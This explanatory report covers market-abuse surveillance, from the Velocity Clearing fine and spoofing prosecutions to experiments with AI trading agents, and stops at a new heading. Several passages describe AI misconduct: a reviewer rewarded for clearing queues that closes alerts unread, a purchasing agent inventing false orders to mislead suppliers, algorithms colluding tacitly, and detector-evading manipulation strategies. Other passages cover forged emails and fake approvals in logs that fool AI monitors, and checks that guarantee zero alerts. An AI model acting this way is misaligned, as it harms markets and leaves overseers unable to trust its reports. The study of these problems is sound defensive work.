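In September 2025 Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker with about 120 registered staff, agreed to pay FINRA and 12 exchanges a total of $1 million in fines for failing to supervise its customers' trading properly. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

*Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, a summary of the FINRA settlement by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Velocity's first surveillance system produced nearly 150,000 alerts for spoofing, wash trading and similar conduct. Staff closed more than 147,000 of them, or 98%, without investigation, about a third on the day they appeared. For part of this time, one employee with other duties handled all the alerts. Velocity also left the system's check for prearranged trades switched off for three years. Once switched on, the check produced more than 10,000 alerts, which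 nobody reviewed.

Velocity replaced the system in July 2023. According to *Letter of Consent No. 2020066741308* (2025), Velocity's settlement with MIAX Pearl, one of the exchanges, the new system generated about 15.2 million alerts. Velocity closed nearly all of them without investigation or action, and in early 2025 more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed. The compliance staff had no training in reviewing alerts. Velocity's written procedures didn't explain how to judge a customer's explanation, when to involve a senior colleague, or whether it mattered that one customer had set off many alerts.

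### A bad detector or too few reviewers

Velocity probably had a different problem with each system. If the first system's alerts were spread over the three and a half years before the change, they averaged about 170 per trading day. Three or four full-time reviewers could have handled that many at ten minutes each, so the main problem with the first system was a lack of staff.

If the count of 15.2 million alerts covers the period up to the settlement, the new system produced around 28,000 alerts each trading day. Reviewing them would have taken more than 570 people, nearly five times Velocity's registered staff. Velocity couldn't realistically have hired that many reviewers, so it needed to change the system's settings or group related alerts together. Grouping alerts by customer would also have shown which customers set off the most.

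We don't know how many of the alerts were right, because almost nobody reviewed them. One person could have reviewed a random sample of 400 in less than two weeks. If none of the 400 was right, the precision was very probably below 1%, and the detector needed work. If 80 were right, Velocity needed more reviewers and perhaps needed to drop some of those customers.

A detector can also fail by producing no alerts. In a case described in Barrentine's *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading*, a coding error stopped a system from monitoring wash trading in warrants, and the firms didn't notice. They also stopped reviewing alerts for almost four years. Barrentine recommends testing a surveillance system whenever its software or hardware changes. Testing it every day with a few known cases would take little effort.

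Low precision can be acceptable if each review is cheap. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, so the company in the first example spends about $1,100 for each bad session it finds. That is good value if a bad session would cost $100,000. But its reviewers would see 111 false alarms for every true one and might stop paying attention. If they wrongly closed a fifth of the true alerts, the company would catch 72 of the 100 bad sessions instead of 90.

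### What happens to official alerts

Few regulators publish figures that follow alerts through to investigations, but the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) did so more than a decade ago. In the first half of 2013, it had 20,938 trading alerts, made 94 inquiries and referred 35 matters for further investigation (ASIC, 2013). In the second half, it had 19,255 alerts, made 102 inquiries and referred 31 matters (ASIC, 2014). In the first half of 2014, it had 17,091 alerts, made 122 inquiries and referred 21 matters (ASIC, 2014).

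Over the 18 months, there was one inquiry for every 180 alerts and one referral for every 660 or so. These ratios don't measure the alerts' precision, because several alerts may concern the same trader and an inquiry may start from a complaint rather than an alert. But they suggest that ASIC could set most alerts aside quickly.

British firms must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report, or STOR, when they suspect insider dealing or manipulation. STORs therefore cover the alerts that a firm still finds suspicious after its own review. The FCA received 3,806 in 2025, of which 679 concerned manipulation and nearly all the rest insider dealing. The total for 2024 was 4,527, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*.

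The FCA aims to assess each report within 30 days. It then usually either closes the case or opens a preliminary review to gather more information. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025) gives the average time from receipt to the end of this process as 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. On 30 September 2025 the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open. According to an earlier response to an information request, the FCA had completed preliminary reviews of 13 reports and opened investigations in four cases. Most of the reviews in that period were unfinished, so the final share that led to investigations may have been quite different.

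Even if most STORs lead nowhere, more than 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations begin with one, according to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*.

The American and Canadian figures cover only the end of the process. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 1,369 market abuse referrals to other authorities in 2024, down from 1,781 in 2020, although the number of market events more than doubled to 716 billion a day. Without the number of alerts, readers cannot tell whether screening improved or FINRA missed more abuse. BLG (2026) reports that CIRO, the self-regulatory body for Canadian investment firms, referred 86 market cases in its 2026 fiscal year, including 32 for manipulation.

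Companies that sell surveillance software also publish figures on false alarms, but they have an interest in the results. *False positives in trade surveillance causing 'alert fatigue'* (Rosenvinge, 2025) reports research by one of them, Eventus. Vendors often advertise large percentage cuts in false alarms, and an engineer at Theta Lake, itself a vendor, advises caution about such claims. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms in the first example by 90%, from 9,999 to 1,000, but also halve the true alerts, from 90 to 45. The vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% cut without mentioning the lost true alerts, so buyers should ask for both figures, measured on their own records.

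### Settling alerts by correction

Many alerts point to real mistakes that don't involve misconduct. FINRA settles some of these through Rapid Remediation, a programme of quick, informal correction that covers more than 40 surveillance patterns and also dealt with the 30 million mislabelled events. According to Talib, FINRA has settled more than 5,000 alerts this way in nearly ten years, including 602 in 2025 and 162 in the first quarter of 2026. Each time, the firm avoids a formal review and an inquiry letter. Since November 2025, firms have also been able to check some of their own errors on an interactive report card, with daily data instead of monthly.

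Correcting the cause of alerts, as firms did with foreign government debt, is better than raising the alert threshold, which would have left the errors in the data. But correction suits only problems that are probably accidental, because warning a suspected spoofer would reveal what FINRA can detect.

An AI developer or an online service could treat accidental faults the same way. If a customer's agents keep retrying a request that will never succeed, the service can send the operator the relevant log entries and close the alert once the retries stop. If the same fault returns several times, a person should investigate. If agents have tried to get around a restriction, the service should skip the informal warning, because the operator may need to preserve evidence first.

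### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens before anybody discovers the mistake:

| False alarm | Who bears the cost | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The reviewer's employer, and the firm if it has to answer questions | Minutes of review, or days for a full inquiry |
| Rejected order | One trader and perhaps a client | A missed trade or a worse price |
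| Kill switch | One firm and its clients | Lost business, and perhaps an unprotected position |
| Pause in one stock | Everyone who wants to trade it | Five minutes without trading, and often wider spreads afterwards |
| Market-wide halt | Everyone in the market | At least 15 minutes in which nobody can sell or hedge |

Markets can therefore tolerate far more false alerts than false stops. Velocity alone had around 28,000 alerts each trading day, while all American stocks together had about 43 pauses a day in 2025.

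The rule for pressing a kill switch, p > C / (C + L), also works for alerts. Here p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of a needless response, and L is the loss a response would prevent. Suppose a bad agent session costs $10,000 if it continues. If a needless review costs $10, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.1%, provided it happens in time to prevent the loss. If a needless stop costs $200 in lost work, stopping the session is worthwhile when the probability is above about 2%.

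In the earlier example, 0.9% of the first screen's alerts were right, so the company should review those sessions but let them continue. After the second screen, 14% were right, which is enough to justify stopping a session before reviewing it. A needless stop could cost far more than $200 if the agent is halfway through moving a database, so the threshold for stopping should be higher in that case.

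### AI reviewers

A language model could serve as the second screen. If it cost five cents an alert, it would review all 10,089 alerts for about $500 a day, compared with about $100,000 for human reviewers at $10 an alert.

Brokers that use AI for supervision remain responsible for its mistakes. According to Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, FINRA expects these firms to have procedures that address the reliability and accuracy of the model and its results. Cook writes that FINRA keeps people involved in its own use of generative AI.

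Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* warns that a system optimised for speed or efficiency can break rules while producing a result that looks compliant. If a company rewards an AI reviewer for clearing its queue, the reviewer may learn to close alerts as Velocity's staff did. The law firm also advises keeping records of how a system reached its result. People would need these records to check the reviewer's decisions.

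An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agents it reviews. Suppose an agent receives a forged email with new bank details for a supplier and sends a payment to that account. A reviewer running the same model reads the same email in the log and may also accept it as genuine. If people treat the reviewer's approval as a second opinion, they will be more confident in the payment than they should be.

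This could undo much of the benefit of the second screen. Suppose 40 of the 90 true alerts involve mistakes of this kind, and the reviewer wrongly closes 80% of them but only 10% of the other 50. The company would then catch 53 bad sessions, compared with 81 if the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the agents'. A test on staged cases would miss the problem unless the cases included mistakes the model tends to make.

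Using another developer's model should help, though models learn from much of the same public text and may share some weaknesses. Giving the reviewer different evidence is probably more effective. In the forged email example, the reviewer could compare the new bank details with those in the company's accounts, and ask a person to call the supplier on a number already on file. The log might also contain a sentence like "the compliance team has approved this payment", which an attacker or the agent could have written. The reviewer should look for the approval in a system that the agent can't edit.

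People can check the reviewer by examining a random sample of the alerts it closes. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agents', it closes about 9,500 alerts a day, nine of them wrongly. Checking 200 of these a day takes about four people and finds a wrong decision roughly every five days. If the reviewer shares the agents' mistakes, it wrongly closes 37 alerts a day, and the same daily sample finds nearly four every five days. In the first case, the company would need about 16 people instead of 210, including the 12 who review the remaining alerts. The people who check the sample also need evidence from outside the log, or the forged email may convince them too.

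## Investigation, penalties and cancelled trades

When a reviewer upholds an alert about possible manipulation, the exchange or FINRA opens an inquiry. Investigators ask the broker which customer placed the orders and why. If the answer doesn't convince them, they collect messages and take testimony. An exchange or FINRA can fine or suspend its own members, but more serious violations can lead to a civil case by the SEC or the CFTC, a criminal prosecution, or both. In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat lists what the SEC considers before it refers a case to prosecutors, including the size of the harm, what the offender stood to gain and any earlier offences.

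A civil regulator must show that its case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a spoofing case, the prosecutor must prove that the trader already intended to cancel an order when placing it.

### Proving intent from code

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, was the first person convicted of spoofing in a US criminal court. The appeal ruling, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes how he used two programs in the autumn of 2011 to place small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In one round of copper trading, which took about two-thirds of a second, large bids helped him sell five contracts. His program then offered 184 contracts, which pushed the price down, and bought five back more cheaply. In ten weeks Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

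His lawyers argued that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing separated his intentions from anybody else's. But the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that worked "like a decoy". The code cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

1. A set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds.
2. Somebody had begun to trade with a large order.
3. The small order had traded in full.

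The second condition is the most revealing, because a trader who wants to buy doesn't normally withdraw as soon as somebody starts to sell. Coscia said that cancelling at that point reduced his risk. A dealer might cancel for that reason, but Coscia's trading record made the explanation hard to believe. On CME, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The court distinguished his orders from legal ones that a trader cancels only if something changes later.

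Coscia had already paid $2.8 million to settle a civil case with the CFTC in 2013. The jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Proving intent without code

Traders at JPMorgan entered their false orders by hand, so prosecutors had no program to show the jury. They relied on trading records, testimony and messages, according to *United States v. Michael Nowak* (Kirsch, 2025), the opinion that upheld three traders' convictions. In 100 episodes, Gregg Smith filled 79% of the contracts in his genuine orders and 0.18% of those in his false ones. Nowak's figures were similar. Three former colleagues admitted spoofing and testified that they had seen Smith or Nowak do it too. One recalled Nowak's coaching before a compliance review: "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Messages between traders showed which orders they wanted to fill.

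Even with this evidence, the jury deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before it convicted Smith and Nowak. CME had begun investigating Smith after another trader complained.

JPMorgan itself paid $920.2 million in September 2020. CFTC (2020) breaks this into $436.4 million in penalties, $311.7 million in compensation and $172.0 million in surrendered gains. It found that the bank had failed to stop the spoofing despite its own surveillance alerts, inquiries from CME and the CFTC, and an allegation by one of its traders. The bank also gave misleading answers early in the investigation, though it later cooperated. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges if the bank met conditions that included reporting future violations.

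### How long the cases took

| Case | Conduct | First criminal charge or arrest | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | August to October 2011 | October 2014 | Three years in prison |
| Sarao | Five years, including the flash crash of May 2010 | April 2015 | $12.9 million forfeited and a year of home detention |
| JPMorgan and its traders | 2008 to 2016 | 2018, when the first trader pleaded guilty | $920.2 million from the bank; prison for Smith and Nowak |

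Navinder Sarao used a custom program called NAVTrader to place and cancel huge sell orders from his parents' house in London, according to The National. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports, and agreed to a forfeiture, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. The charges originally carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He had spent four months in jail when a judge sentenced him in January 2020, almost ten years after the flash crash. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation".

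That cooperation may have been more useful than a long prison sentence. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that Sarao taught investigators how to recognise cheating in the order book, and that the government used what he told them to reprogram its detection software. Prosecutors then charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing.

### Do the penalties deter?

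A trader who thinks only about money will avoid spoofing if:

chance of being caught × total payment if caught > gain

If the $172 million that JPMorgan surrendered is a fair measure of its gains, $920 million was enough to deter a bank that thought its chance of being caught was above about 19%. Most victims can't help raise that chance, because each may lose very little. One trading firm testified that it lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds.

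The evidence that penalties deter is suggestive at best. Congress banned spoofing in futures by name in 2010, but JPMorgan's traders carried on, so the ban alone seems to have had little effect. According to the Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, substantially all of the traders' misconduct came before May 2015, when the bank pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets. Prosecutors had also charged Coscia and Sarao by then. But after its plea the bank hired hundreds of compliance officers and improved its surveillance, so closer supervision may have mattered more than fear of prosecution.

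CME's figures are also hard to interpret. Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026) reports that notices about disruptive practices fell sharply, but traders may be behaving better or CME may be detecting less misconduct. Some traders still take the risk. In June 2026 the fund founder Mingran Wang pleaded guilty over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The SEC said he had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded securities. Appel's *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* (2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit $1.3 million and faced five years in prison.

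In the United States, the SEC's enforcement actions fell 40% in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The 2025 figure was the lowest in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. These totals cover every kind of securities case, and manipulation cases are a small part of them. The SEC's leaders say that counts are a poor measure of success, and SEC (2026) reports that two-thirds of its standalone cases charged at least one individual. WilmerHale expects the agency's new AI office to find anomalies earlier.

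The CFTC, which supervises the markets where Coscia and Sarao traded, has lost a quarter of its staff since January 2025, according to Banking Dive. In early 2026 it had one commissioner instead of the usual five. That commissioner, its chairman, wanted "the minimum effective dose of regulation", the law firm Paul, Weiss reports. The agency's 2027 budget request would add only three people to its enforcement division, according to *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action*, from Senator Reed's office. The agency still brings some cases, and in May 2026 it ordered a New York trader to pay $200,000 for spoofing. But unless better detection has made up for the lost staff, a spoofer's chance of being caught has probably fallen.

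### Cancelling trades

Penalties come years later, but exchanges can undo some harm the same day by cancelling trades at plainly wrong prices. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. They chose that figure after the event, so nobody trading during the crash could have known which trades would stand.

Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash, so the 60% line is $16. When almost nobody else is willing to buy, a dealer buys 10,000 shares at $15.90, sells them at $17 a few seconds later and seems to have made $11,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale. The dealer now owes 10,000 shares that it doesn't have, and the price is back at $40. Buying them costs $400,000, but the dealer received only $170,000 from the sale, so it loses $230,000.

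A dealer that expects its purchases to be cancelled will stop buying, which makes the crash worse. Many firms told SEC and CFTC staff that they were worried about the 60% threshold and how the exchanges had chosen it.

The exchanges therefore adopted fixed thresholds for cancelling trades in September 2010. If an event affected one to four stocks, a trade during normal hours had to be at least 10% from the reference price for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for those above that. The threshold was 10% for events affecting five to 19 stocks and 30% for those affecting 20 or more. Traders normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review. Knight Capital's faulty router traded in 154 stocks in 2012, so the 30% threshold applied, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six. Knight bore nearly all of its loss, while the firms that had traded with it could rely on their trades.

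Since 2022, exchanges have generally let a trade stand if it took place inside the limit up–limit down band during normal hours. A rule that blocks bad prices in advance therefore also removes most of the doubt about whether a trade will later be cancelled.

### Reporting failures

Exchanges must also report faults in their own systems under Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014. The regulation covers clearing houses, FINRA and some other central systems too, but not ordinary brokers, so Knight wouldn't have had to report under it. The SEC proposed in 2023 to include the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

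In 2024 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange paid $10 million to settle a case about an intrusion that its exchanges should have reported to the SEC at once. Its staff had instead spent four days deciding that the intrusion was minor.

Two American states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges and other central systems | Disruptions, intrusions and breaches of rules by their systems | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours; quarterly for minor disruptions and intrusions |
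| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Fifteen days gives a developer time to find the cause, but many companies may be running the same model and could repeat the fault in the meantime. Regulation SCI addresses this by requiring a short notice first and a full report later, which would suit AI incidents too.

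The state laws also cover far less. California's definition of a critical incident includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company whose agents sent 10,000 wrong refunds would not have to report them. It would be useful to require operators of large fleets to file a quarterly count of smaller failures, so that a regulator could see whether the same fault was appearing at many companies, without reading a notice for every wrong refund.

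### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A fine can persuade a bank to hire compliance officers, but Coscia's code would have run the same way whatever the penalty. Manabat similarly argues that AI systems face neither the social pressure nor the legal penalties that restrain people. A developer can fix the problem by retraining or withdrawing a faulty model, but this does not act as a deterrent. Penalties for what agents do therefore have to fall on a person or company, and they work only if an investigator can trace those actions to them.

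Some people think ordinary liability is enough. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 similarly bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Market regulators don't always need to prove intent. The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate controls, although nobody there had meant to flood the market.

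The opposing view is that liability fails when nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it. Suppose a shop tells its agent to reduce purchasing costs, and the agent invents a way to mislead suppliers with false orders. Unlike Coscia's request for a decoy, the shop's instruction isn't evidence of intent to deceive. If no agent had done this before, the shop may also have taken every precaution a court would consider reasonable. California's law leaves companies free to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. Manabat thinks existing duties reduce the risk of insider trading by AI systems but don't fully cover it, and wants financial firms to adopt specific policies.

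Incident reports would narrow this gap, because an operator can hardly call a fault unforeseeable once other companies have reported it. A stricter rule would make the operator pay for its agents' harm even if it wasn't careless. This would encourage operators to keep agents away from tasks where mistakes are very expensive, but only if they could afford to pay. Suppose a company worth $100,000 runs agents with a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1,000 a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would help, much as a broker's capital backs its customers' trades.

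Making only the operator pay would also be a mistake when the fault is in the model. If 5,000 companies each lose $200 to the same fault, none has much reason to investigate, and none can retrain the model. The developer can, so it should bear part of the cost. Liability works least well when many operators' agents cause harm together though each acted reasonably on its own, and in those cases a pause is more useful than a lawsuit.

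### Which actions can be undone

An exchange can cancel a trade because it holds the record of both sides and the money usually doesn't move until the next business day. Few of an agent's actions are as easy to reverse:

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a database | Usually, from a backup or a log of changes | Decisions people made from the wrong data |
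| Paying by card | Often, by a refund or a dispute | Weeks of delay |
| Sending money to a fraudster's bank account | Only if the bank can recover the money in time | The loss |
| Posting a password in public | No, but the owner can replace it | Anything somebody did with it first |
| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | No | Copies that nobody can trace |

Even a reversible action can cause the dealer's problem. Suppose a shop's agent sells 50 cameras for $30 each instead of $300, and the buyer's agent immediately resells 20 of them for $200 each. If the shop cancels the whole sale, the buyer still owes its customers 20 cameras and must now buy them at the full price of $300 each.

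An online marketplace could avoid this by announcing a cancellation rule in advance. It might let either side cancel within 30 minutes if the price was less than half the previous week's average. The buyer's agent could then wait half an hour before reselling a $30 camera, but safely resell a $200 one immediately. A cancellation rule can't help with the confidential file, so an operator has to stop that email before the agent sends it.

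## Experiments with AI trading agents under market controls

AI agents now trade with real money, though mostly for small investors. The American broker Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 of its customers had opened accounts for AI agents by late September, four months after it first allowed them. The agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, though many of these were probably requests for prices and other data. The company then announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can turn this requirement off.

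Professional firms are more cautious. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders still consider agents that trade a distant prospect, partly because an agent might go rogue. Because agents do so little real trading, researchers have relied on simulated markets.

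### Two Claude models and a set of order checks

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how pre-order checks and surveillance rules work on AI agents. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in a simulated order book for 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, a list of its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then replied with new orders.

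In half of the sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (standard bundles of shares) cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a dealer. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Some sessions had only a position limit, while others had further checks that rejected an order if it was too large, if it would trade with the agent's own waiting order, or if it would leave the agent with orders at more than two prices on the same side of the market. The fullest set of checks also capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side. Afterwards, a detector searched the record for trades the agent had made with itself and for patterns that resemble spoofing and layering.

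The buying agents set off no alerts. The dealers set off alerts in 15 sessions, all for self-matches. These were probably mistakes, since an agent gains nothing by trading with itself in this simulation. The table compares dealers with and without the fullest set of checks. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the number of lots an agent bought and the number it sold.

| Model and prompt | Alerts without checks | Alerts with checks | Fills without checks | Fills with checks |
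|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 lots | 18.1 lots |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The checks stopped every self-match but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Of the 89 orders they rejected, 63 broke the rule about a third price, 16 would have been self-matches and nine exceeded the cap on total size. The third-price rule guards against layering, which the detector never found in these sessions, even without the checks. Most of the rejected orders were therefore probably legitimate quotes, and a check for self-matches alone might have removed the alerts with a much smaller loss of fills.

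The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and the reminder reduced its fills by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. An operator can't assume that an instruction that improves one model will improve another, even when both come from the same developer.

The experiment tested only two models, with one wording of each prompt, in a market with one stock and no rival traders who adapt. The comparisons exclude the 118 sessions in which the model gave at least one unreadable reply.

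### When zero alerts is guaranteed

With the checks on, Sonnet set off no alerts, but it hadn't learned to avoid trading with itself. It tried to trade with itself 16 times, and the checks rejected the orders. The detector could find only self-matches that took place, and the checks prevented them, so it would have found none however careless the agent was.

Nandi and colleagues prove that the same can happen with limits on size. Suppose other traders usually have 10 lots waiting at the best price. The check limits the agent's waiting orders on one side to twice that amount, and the detector looks for at least three times that amount. Once an order is on the book it can only shrink, as parts of it trade or the agent cancels it, so:

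agent's waiting orders ≤ 20 lots < 30 lots

This alert can never occur. In general, if the check allows m times the usual amount and the detector looks for k times that amount, there will be no such alerts when m is less than k. This is true whether or not the agent is honest, and whether or not the detector works.

Rejected orders are better evidence of how the agent behaves. A supervisor can test the detector by running it on orders recorded with the checks off. Neither method measures how much harm remains. In one test, the cap on total size eliminated every alert that a scripted spoofing strategy had triggered, but the strategy still gained about half as much from moving the price as it had without the cap.

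### Evasive strategies and honest dealers

Agents with honest tasks may never come across a detector's weaknesses, so the researchers also used programs to search for manipulative strategies. The programs found some that benefited from misleading the market without breaking any of the detector's fixed rules. Many of these strategies set off alerts when tested on real share prices, which move more than the simulated ones. Repeating the search on real prices removed most of these alerts, but sometimes it also removed much of the benefit.

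A learned detector caught the evasive strategies in all 2,400 test sessions, but it had trained on strategies of the same kind and might miss new ones. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest simulated dealer that often replaced its quotes. It flagged none of the 400 sessions by four other honest traders, so false alarms in a real market might fall mainly on the busiest dealers. If one in 1,000 of those dealers' sessions were manipulative, the detector would raise about 150 false alerts for each true one.

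Measuring who benefits from the effect of waiting orders on prices doesn't solve the problem, because another honest dealer, which left its quotes in place for longer, benefited more than any of the evasive strategies did.

Tightening the limits also hampers honest trading. A cap of twice the usual depth hardly affected programs that carry out clients' orders. Halving the cap shut two honest dealers out of the market almost entirely, and one of the client programs completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

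The researchers also asked Sonnet to search for evasive strategies. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and one prompt, and a person who wants to manipulate a market can run the same search with an ordinary program.

### Collusion without communication

Trading programs can also harm a market without anyone intending it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know what a share is worth and choose how much to trade in each round. Others trade at random, and a market maker sets the price, seeing only the total demand.

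The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program estimates how profitable each action is in each situation, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The programs can't communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they learn to trade less than they would if they were competing, which keeps the price from moving against them and raises their profits.

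A simplified example shows why this pays. Two traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $52, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by 10 cents:

| What they do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 6,667 each | $51.33 | $4,444 each |
| Both hold back | 5,000 each | $51.00 | $5,000 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 5,000 and 7,500 | $51.25 | $3,750 and $5,625 |

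A trader can gain $625 by cheating once, so something must keep both traders from doing so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms that can, and they call the one that depends on punishment "artificial intelligence". If the price reaches $51.25 instead of $51.00, the trader who held back can tell that the other bought more, and responds by trading heavily for several rounds. Each round of ordinary competition costs the cheat $556 compared with holding back, so two rounds cost more than it gained. Punishment works only when there is little random trading, because random trading could also have raised the price.

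The other mechanism, "artificial stupidity", can work even when random trading is heavy. If random trading moves the price by $1 against a trader, it costs the trader $7,500 on an order for 7,500 shares but $5,000 on one for 5,000. After bad luck with a large order, a program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and rarely places it again, so the estimate may never be corrected, even if the order is profitable on average. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the order until its estimate falls to the true average. Programs that learn this way tend to stop placing large orders, and each profits when the others do the same.

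One objection is that Q-learning needs a vast number of rounds in a market that stays the same, while real markets change. Training the programs in simulation before risking money partly answers this objection, but programs that learned to cooperate with simulated rivals might not cooperate with real ones.

Real firms also use different methods, and a newcomer that traded heavily could take some of the profit. This objection is strong while methods vary, but it weakens if many firms buy the same model or copy the most profitable program.

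Language models don't learn by Q-learning, so results from Q-learning agents may not apply to them, but there is some evidence that they can reach a similar outcome. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went. However, those models were pricing products, and share trading would give them much noisier information about their rivals' actions.

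Other traders lose the same amount whether or not this counts as collusion. The distinction matters for penalties, because competition law usually requires an agreement and the programs made none. The usual surveillance would miss this behavior, because no single order is suspicious. A supervisor would have to compare the programs' combined profits with what competition should produce. In a simulation, researchers can also make one program trade heavily and see whether the others punish it, but this test would reveal only the first mechanism.

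### Bubbles among language models

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, studied whether language models produce price bubbles. They tested 14 models using a design that economists have long used with human volunteers. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods.

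Each period, cash earned 5% and a share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability. The average payment was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units. The experimenters kept this value constant by buying back all the shares at a fixed price at the end. The agents knew the probabilities, so they had enough information to calculate the value.

The AI trading agents still behaved much like human investors. They tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, and they expected recent price changes to continue. They acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do, which could make a shared mistake more dangerous. During bubbles, they wrote in their reasoning that they were chasing momentum and riding the bubble.

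Prompts that suppressed these habits made the bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts that strengthened them made the bubbles larger. This effect in both directions is good evidence that the wording caused the change. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use "cognitive guardrails" in prompts to stabilize markets. This might help, but the conduct reminder in TradeGauntlet affected two models differently, so a regulator would have to test a required prompt on each model. An operator could also change the prompt later, so prompts are a useful addition to limits outside the model but a poor replacement for them.

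The central banks' experiments on herding, called Project Logos, simulate markets of language-model agents. The Bank of England runs them with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Breeden gave no results in June but said such work could also explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

### A false headline and a few hundred agents

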